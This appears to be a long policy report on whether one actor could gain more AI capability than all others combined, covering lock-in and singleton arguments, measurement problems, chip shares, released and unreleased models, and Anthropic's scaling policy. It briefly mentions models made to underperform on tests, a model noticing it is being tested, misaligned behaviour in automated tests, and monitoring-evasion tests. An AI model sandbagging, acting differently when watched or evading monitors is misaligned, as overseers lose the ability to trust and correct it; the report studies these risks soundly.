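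The ruling group might also split. If a dozen executives and officials took power together, they would have to decide whom the AI obeys when they disagree, and each would have reason to secretly change that decision. Copies of Stalin might also split, because they would share his goals at first, but also his ambition, and each might want to be in charge. A single AGI that everyone had to obey would prevent some of these conflicts, provided the group agreed on its instructions before falling out.

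Hanson adds that any power on Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule could not last forever. But a billion years is about 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, so for most purposes it hardly differs from forever. Nearer threats, such as disease and natural disasters, have brought down past governments, but MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage most of them.

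Few people have tried to estimate how likely lock-in is. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and he made the estimate long before today's AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says such outcomes are not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. Resistance would be less of an obstacle as the leading actor's advantage over its rivals grew.

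### Could a permanent world authority be good?

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, prevent a rush to colonise space that would use up shared resources, and stop competition from pushing evolution in terrible directions. It would not have to be oppressive. A machine in charge could be nearly invisible, guaranteeing security and leaving people to pursue their own goals. He thinks Earth will more likely than not end up with some kind of singleton.

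Bostrom also gives the main objection to his own case, which is that the whole civilisation goes bad if a singleton does, whereas other states can survive when one goes bad. A good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but those societies could not overrule it if it later changed its policy.

His argument gives little support to an AI leader that wants to take charge of the world. He hopes a singleton would prevent, among other dangers, a single state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He suggests that a singleton created before anyone gained such a lead could have shared the benefits more fairly. He also warns that creating one by force could be damaging and risky while other powers can still fight back.

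Even a singleton created by agreement could go wrong. 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians could capture global institutions set up to control dangerous technology. Hanson makes a similar criticism of MacAskill, who wants to entrench some institutions now to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values later. Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself cause the lock-in MacAskill fears.

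Entrenchment can still be useful on a smaller scale. Two countries could program their armies to obey a treaty and let each other verify this, which might prevent a war that neither wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a treaty could bind them forever, even if both came to regret it. The countries could include an expiry date or a procedure for amending the treaty, like the one in the American Constitution. That would let them correct mistakes but also make the promise less reliable, because a country that disliked the treaty could wait for it to expire.

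## How could the threshold be measured?

No instrument measures effective AI labour directly, so an assessor would have to estimate it from things that are easier to observe, such as chips, test scores or the pace of research. Each of these covers only part of the formula copies × speed × quality.

A modest error in one part can change the result. Suppose Dune drops out of the invented world, Alder has 40 units of computing power, and Birch and Cedar have 30 each. Alder has 40% of the total computing power, so by that measure alone it is below the combined threshold. But if its models do twice as much work per unit as its rivals' models, it has 80 units of effective labour against their 60, which puts it over the threshold.

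| Alder's work per unit of computing power, relative to its rivals' | Alder's labour | Rivals' labour | Alder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 1.4 | 56 | 60 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 64 | 60 | 52% |
| 2.0 | 80 | 60 | 57% |

The verdict flips at a ratio of 1.5. An assessor who estimates the ratio at 1.6, give or take 10%, can't tell which side of the line Alder is on. For an actor with a share s of the world's computing power, the verdict flips at a ratio of

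(1 − s) / s

All other actors combined have 3 times as much computing power as an actor with a quarter of the total, twice as much as one with a third and about 1.2 times as much as one with 45%.

There are six main candidates for a measure.

| Measure | What it captures | Can it be added across actors? | Who holds the data | How an actor could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power | How many copies an actor could run | Yes | Chip makers, cloud companies, the actor | Rent through other firms or hide data centres |
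| Benchmark index | Quality of the best system | No | Anyone, for released models | Train for the tests, or make the model do badly on purpose |
| Length of tasks | How long a task the best system can finish | No | Testers such as METR | Train on tasks like those in the test |
| Effective AI labour | All the work an actor's AI can do | Yes | Mostly the actor | Misreport copies, speed or quality |
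| Rate of research progress | How fast the actor's AI is improving | No | Mostly the actor | Choose a convenient baseline |
| Lead time | How far behind the next actor is | No | Each actor knows only its own side | Delay releases |

### Computing power

An assessor can count chips because somebody made and sold each one. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimated the total computing capacity of AI chips from all the major designers and found that it had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

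Dividing that total among actors is harder because AI companies rent many of their chips. If Alder rents 10 of its 40 units from a cloud company, Alder decides what those chips do, but the owner may be able to cut off Alder's access. An assessor who counted those chips for both companies would also inflate the total.

Spending is a possible proxy for computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that designs its own chips may pay much less for the same computing power than one that buys them.

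Anyone measuring the threshold must also decide which chips to count. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Chips do no other work while they are training the next model, and customers decide what to do with the labour they buy. Alder could still reassign both sets of chips. If it sells half of its 80 units of labour, it uses only 40 itself, but it could stop serving customers and take back the rest. A threshold meant to warn of what Alder could do should probably count all 80.

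The same amount of computing power can also do different amounts of work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If Alder's rivals were a year behind in this respect alone, Alder would pass the ratio of 1.5 without having a better model.

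### Benchmark scores and task lengths

Benchmarks measure quality, which a chip count does not, but many stop being useful once the best models do well. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Two models near that limit could differ greatly in ability.

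An index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale. But a score of 160 doesn't represent twice as much capability as a score of 80, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 100 to every score on its index, the ranking of models and the gaps between them would stay the same, but 80 and 160 would become 180 and 260, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.4. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* measured progress at the frontier as about 0.6 units a year, while the trend on its public index is 16.6 points a year.

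The gaps carry some information. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that recent progress was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 30-fold a year. If 16.6 points correspond to a 30-fold increase, one point corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 and two points to about 1.5. A factor of 1.5 is enough to reverse the verdict in Alder's case if labour rises in proportion.

Scores are rarely that precise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. On the same rough conversion, the ends of that range differ by a factor of four. An assessor may know the gap between two models more precisely than either score, because some errors affect both scores in the same way.

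Any conversion also averages over different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 and led on mathematics but not on software engineering. An actor could therefore be over the combined threshold in one field and under it in another.

A model with twice the time horizon on METR's test can finish tasks twice as long, but it doesn't necessarily do twice as much work. Time horizons also can't be added across actors, since two models that each manage ten-hour tasks aren't equivalent to one that manages twenty-hour tasks. Newsroom America reports that the latest version of the test adds much longer tasks whose human completion times METR has estimated, which makes the hours less certain.

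### How much more work a better model does

Effective AI labour is the right quantity to add up, but this requires expressing quality as a number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains one method, which measures improvements in software by how much less computing power it needs to reach the same capability. If Alder needs 20 units of computing power to train a model and Birch needs 40 to train an equally capable one, Alder's training software is twice as efficient.

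That ratio may depend on the size of the training run, because some innovations help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, at 2023 levels of computing power, to two such innovations. These were the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a new balance between model size and training data. Progress can look exponential or zero depending on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

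Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which an innovation makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in very large ones. If the same factors applied to Alder's labour, Alder would have 44 units against 60 using the small-run factor, and 160 using the large-run factor. The problem is smaller when actors train models of similar size, because an assessor can then compare them at that size. Davidson wants AI companies to publish their data on algorithmic progress.

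Training efficiency is also an indirect guide to work done. An assessor could instead give each actor's AI the same sample of real tasks and record how much acceptable work it produced per unit of computing power. This would measure the ratio in the first table directly, at least for those tasks, but the assessor would have to run every actor's best system.

Without such a test, small differences in test scores could hide large differences in labour. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson infers from METR's investigation of Anthropic that a moderate rise in the index recently produced a large rise in quality-adjusted labour for AI research.

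### Pace and lead time

The rate of research progress helps to predict whether an actor's lead will grow, and at least one company already uses it as a threshold. But it is a poor measure of an actor's current share of AI capability, because a company that improves twice as fast as the leader may still be far behind.

The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold at which AI's contribution to research doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If normal progress is a ninefold gain a year, doubled progress is an 81-fold gain, not 18-fold. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the input doesn't necessarily double the progress.

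To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without much help from AI. Nobody can observe that hypothetical progress, so the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold appears to have been met. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely between methods.

Lead time has a similar weakness. An assessor can measure how long a rival took to match an old system, but can only forecast how long one will take to match the leader's newest system.

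Release dates are a poor guide to when a company reached a given capability, even in retrospect. By September 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its own version of the Epoch index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. In early December, the company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anyone who dated Anthropic's progress by its releases would have been at least two months behind. A two-month error changes the estimated ratio of labour by a factor of about 1.35 at sixfold annual growth, and by a factor of nearly 3 at 625-fold annual growth.

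### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about a different measure of quality, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before. If it is as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely continuations, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

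OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, and that most other techniques put that intelligence to use. He wants developers to compare themselves by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also thinks that perplexity sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

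OpenAI published its own figures as evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while the company's latest models score below 0.8. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figure had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

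Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The scores below use Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

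| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

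Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. For example, they could change the last stage of pretraining without weakening the finished model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to text containing a Z, but it could be extremely capable. Faking a low score on a general capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

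The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Among four recent models, those with larger and stronger pretrained versions showed less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the strongest of the four was the most likely to notice it was being tested.

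Ivanov compared 19 openly available reasoning models to estimate how much recent progress is not reflected in perplexity. Among models with equal perplexity, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. This suggests that about half of the progress (35% to 75%) would continue even if perplexity stayed fixed. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

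Kaplan argued separately against relying on the computing power used in training, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, while outsiders had usually assumed much more. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and produce training data.

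This is strong evidence that the size of one training run is a poor guide to what a model can do. It is weaker evidence about the causes of progress, because a company may have found its better algorithms by running a very large number of experiments. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN worried that the figure undermined agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models might still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

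Perplexity is also hard to use for the combined threshold because it can't be added across actors and the published figures can't be compared. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different texts and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that models also divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes the score. An outside assessor could make the scores comparable by testing every model on the same unseen text and correcting for how each one divides it. Ivanov did this for the open models and got similar results with computer code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. For closed models, the companies would have to cooperate.

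### What outsiders can't see

Hidden models can cause errors in both directions. If Alder conceals its best system, an assessor will underestimate its share and may warn too late. If a rival conceals some of its capability, Alder's share will look too large. Suppose Alder's models do 1.4 times as much work per unit, which gives it 56 units of labour against its rivals' combined 60. If Birch hides 10 of its 30 units, the assessor sees 56 against 50 and wrongly concludes that Alder is over the threshold. A rival that wants governments to restrain Alder has a reason to do this.

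Tests can also underestimate systems that everyone knows about. Anthropic's comparison used the best internal settings for its own Claude models and public settings for OpenAI's, as 机器之心 notes, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Letting a model think for longer, or running many copies on one problem, can improve its results. An assessor would need to test every actor's AI with the resources its owner would use.

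Secrecy between states is harder to deal with than secrecy between companies. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and its power supply, and trade records can help estimate how many chips a country has imported, but neither reveals much about the models. If training capable models takes less computing power than outsiders assumed, a secret programme could also be smaller and harder to find. It would still need many chips to supply a large share of the world's AI labour, so a search for computing power should be better at finding a large secret AI workforce than a single secret model.

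### False alarms and late alarms

Suppose an assessor's estimate of the ratio between Alder's labour and its rivals' combined labour could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the estimate puts Alder at 40% of the total, Alder's true share could already be 50%. The assessor can't be sure that Alder has passed half until the estimate exceeds 60%. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2, the assessor can't tell whether Alder has passed half when the estimate is between 33% and 67%.

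An alarm set at 40% would therefore almost never be late, but it could go off when Alder's true share was only 31%. An alarm set at 60% would avoid false alarms but might not go off until Alder's true share was 69%. A late alarm is the worse mistake if a leader could make its power permanent, but a false alarm may lead people to ignore the next one.

Repeated measurement creates more chances for a false alarm. If each quarterly assessment has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 64%. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to less than 5%, but would add a three-month delay. If Alder's labour doubled relative to its rivals' in that time, its share could rise from 35% to 52%.

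### One threshold or several warning signs

A single threshold is easy to explain, and an actor that crosses it can't point to another measure on which it looks harmless. But the assessment then depends on one uncertain estimate. An assessor could instead use several signs, such as a high share of computing power, a large gap in test scores, a long lead time, accelerating research, and an internal model far better than any model on sale.

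The rule for combining the signs of danger matters a great deal. Suppose there are five independent signs, each with a 5% chance of appearing when there is no danger and an 80% chance when there is.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 23% | Over 99% |
| At least three signs | 0.1% | 94% |
| All five signs | Almost zero | 33% |

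Requiring three signs looks much better than either extreme, but real signs would not be independent. If most of the data came from Alder, one false report could affect several signs at once.

A graded system goes further by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. For example, an actor with a third of the world's computing power might have to report more often, and one whose research sped up sharply might have to accept outside testing. More serious measures could wait until the range of plausible estimates for an actor's share of AI labour included half. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

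The main disadvantage is that the actor can dispute each new step. A graded system also needs a final step at which somebody has to act, and for that step the assessor would still have to estimate the actor's share of AI labour. But the early steps need much less precision, and the reporting they require could improve the final estimate.

### What an outside assessor would need

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the closest precedent. According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. This is much of what an assessor needs to judge quality and pace at one company.

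To estimate a share of the world total, the assessor would also need a list of the chips each actor owns or rents, and records of how the actor divides them between training, experiments, customers and its own AI workers. Cloud invoices and electricity bills could help to check the list and the records. The assessor would also need to run each actor's best internal model with the same settings and resources that the actor's own staff use. Above all, it would need similar access to every major rival, because it couldn't make the comparison with data on Alder alone.

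Companies have begun to offer some of this. Anthropic now publishes measurements of how it allocates its computing power, and it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. Neither commitment covers rivals in other countries, and a state that considers AI a military secret is unlikely to admit a foreign assessor.

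The assessor would also need the right to publish its verdict. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's report, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An assessor of the combined threshold could publish less, perhaps only a range for each actor's share, and keep the technical details confidential, but rivals would have to trust the range without being able to check it. Full access wouldn't settle every dispute, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to combine it.

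## How concentrated is AI capability now?

Outsiders can't yet add up every actor's AI labour, but public estimates cover two of its main ingredients: how good the best released models are and how much computing power each actor owns or uses.

### The best released models

In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart.

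Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported two days later that it scored 174 on the index. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead represents roughly four months of progress. But by 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). OpenAI can't have built a model in eight days, so the gap between the two companies was probably smaller than the gap between their released models.

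Five points is also within the index's margin of error, since Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, a range of 158 to 169.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, but none kept it for more than 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks. A company can stay ahead for longer by overtaking its own model, as OpenAI did when o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days from September 2024 to March 2025.

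Which model leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology, though it too was weak at software engineering. On tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, however, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

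### Open-weight and Chinese models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough chips can run it. This limits how far ahead a leader can get, because every rival with enough chips can use a model at least as good as the best open one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights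 on 4 November.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch's average of about four months and calculates about 4.4 months from METR's data on task lengths. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, based on comparing the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed ones.

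| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch's general index, average | About 4 months |
| METR's task lengths | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese companies also sell closed models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scores 153 on Epoch's general index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached that level six months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in May, scores 161.

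### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI, Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, largely because it designs its own chips. Clawdbytes (2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI chips at roughly a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. longform.social gives Epoch's totals for the four companies other than Google, which can be used to calculate approximate shares. These totals are in units of the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

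| Owner | Computing power, in millions of H100s | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | 1 | 5% |

Google would have to double its share to own half. The three largest owners together have about 54%.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to which AI developers use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and Epoch AI notes that Google divides its own among its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, other products and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

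| Developer | Central estimate, in millions of H100s | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of all the AI computing power then in operation, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend content or serve cloud customers, though its owners could reassign some of it to frontier AI.

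These estimates are a year old, and the order may have changed since. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the two years before them. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic was therefore probably closer to OpenAI by then than the table suggests. SpaceX has also begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

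### Companies or countries

American companies together own more than half of the world's AI computing power, though no single company does. The five largest owners are all American, and their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen.

Hidden chips are unlikely to change this result. If Chinese companies had three times as many chips as Epoch counted, their share would be about 14%, and the five American companies would still own about 65%. American companies also have the best models, so the United States would be well past the combined threshold if it counted as one actor.

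The United States doesn't currently behave like a single actor. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each decide what their AI does, and they compete for customers. In June 2026 Anthropic closed access to its Fable and Mythos models after the government intervened, according to the newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. But blocking one company's product takes much less control than directing the work of every company's AI. If the government did take charge of all the companies, as in the earlier merger example, the United States would cross the threshold without a new chip or a better model.

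### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it was unusually good at hacking. The company limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*). Anthropic warned that the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Companies and governments around the world wanted access.

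The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but notes that cyber performance was already rising quickly.

In an Epoch AI review of the public evidence, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Project Glasswing coincided with a surge in both reported flaws and spending, so some of the extra discoveries may have come from the extra spending.

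Rivals caught up in less than seven months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it scored 162 on Epoch's cybersecurity index against 165 for Mythos Preview. Axios reported that by mid-May, outside tests suggested a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. Chauvin and colleagues still considered Mythos Preview well ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so its lead in that skill may have lasted longer.

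By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. The best open-weight model scored 160, so six months after the announcement, actors relying on open models still had nothing as good as Mythos Preview on this index.

Anthropic widened access after nine weeks, when it released Fable 5, a model from the same family. It still restricts access to its most capable systems. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November the company sold Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans but kept Mythos 5.2, a twin without the same safeguards, for vetted groups.

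Anthropic was far below the combined threshold during this episode. It used less than a fifth of the five developers' total computing power, and its lead was largest in one skill. Even so, Anthropic decided which companies would get early help defending their software, and governments had to ask for that help. Cotra warns of a much larger version of this dependence, in which no second company offers a similar product a few weeks later.

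### How good are the unreleased models?

The main uncertainty is how far unreleased models exceed released ones. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The internal model that Anthropic had by September still outscored every model the company was selling in early December.

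Each of these gaps is a minimum, because the model existed before anyone outside the company heard of it. The companies also chose to disclose these gaps, and a government with a secret military model would have less reason to do so.

If every company holds back its best model for about three months, the order of the leading companies stays roughly the same, but people who rely on open models are six months behind instead of three. If only one company does this, it has a three-month lead that no public index shows.

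### Distance from the combined threshold

Suppose, as a deliberately extreme case, that only the AI of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic counts, and that their models are equally good. On Epoch's central estimates of computing power, OpenAI, the largest company, would have 39% of the total. In October, Google's best model was three points behind OpenAI's. On the rough conversion used earlier, this gap would reduce the value of Google's computing power by a factor of about 1.8 and raise OpenAI's share to 46%, which is still less than half.

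Even that share is below half, and the calculation leaves out at least 60% of the world's AI computing power. Under these assumptions, a company could exceed half only if the estimates were badly wrong in its favour. For example, Google would have 55% if its computing power use were at the top of its estimated range and the other two companies' use were at the bottom of theirs.

If all the world's computing power is counted, a company could cross the threshold only if its AI did far more work per chip than everyone else's. The table applies the earlier lead-time formula to Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025. It shows how long a lead each company would need over all other actors if AI labour from the same chips grew 30-fold or sixfold a year.

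| Company | Share of world computing power | Work per chip, relative to everyone else's | Lead needed at 30-fold growth | Lead needed at sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% | 6–9 times | 6–8 months | 12–15 months |
| Google DeepMind | 9–14% | 6–10 times | 7–8 months | 12–15 months |
| Anthropic | 7–10% | 9–14 times | 8–9 months | 15–18 months |

Among released models, no company has a lead of that size over its closest competitors. The published figures can't rule out such a lead among unreleased models, but the company would have to be that far ahead of its rivals' unreleased models too.

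## Which policies and laws act on an actor's lead?

No company policy or AI law in force appears to take effect when one actor has more AI capability than all others combined. A bill or draft treaty on AI may contain such a test, but no prominent example has emerged. The nearest provision is a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, that applies when the company is ahead. European competition law uses the same threshold, but applies it to sales.

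Governments have more often tried to extend a lead than to limit one. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Weeks later, the United States restricted exports of those chips to China. Sullivan's goal has no upper limit, so an American lead over everyone else combined would count as a success.

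### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's commitment about being ahead depends on a threshold in the same policy for AI that automates research. AI reaches the threshold when it can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

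For now the company tests only for the automation of AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits AI's current strengths. It also notes that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, the test described in the section on measurement. For this second test, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

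The two tests compare Anthropic's AI with its own staff and its progress with its own past progress. Although the reference to the balance of power suggests a comparison between actors, neither test includes one, so Anthropic could meet the threshold while in third place.

The July version also made the second test harder to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. The July version also requires progress to be double the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

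Suppose that Alder's progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI researchers kept it at ninefold. Alder would have passed the April comparison, because it made two years of threefold progress in one year. To pass the July comparison, it would need 81-fold progress in a year. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may continue without speeding up.

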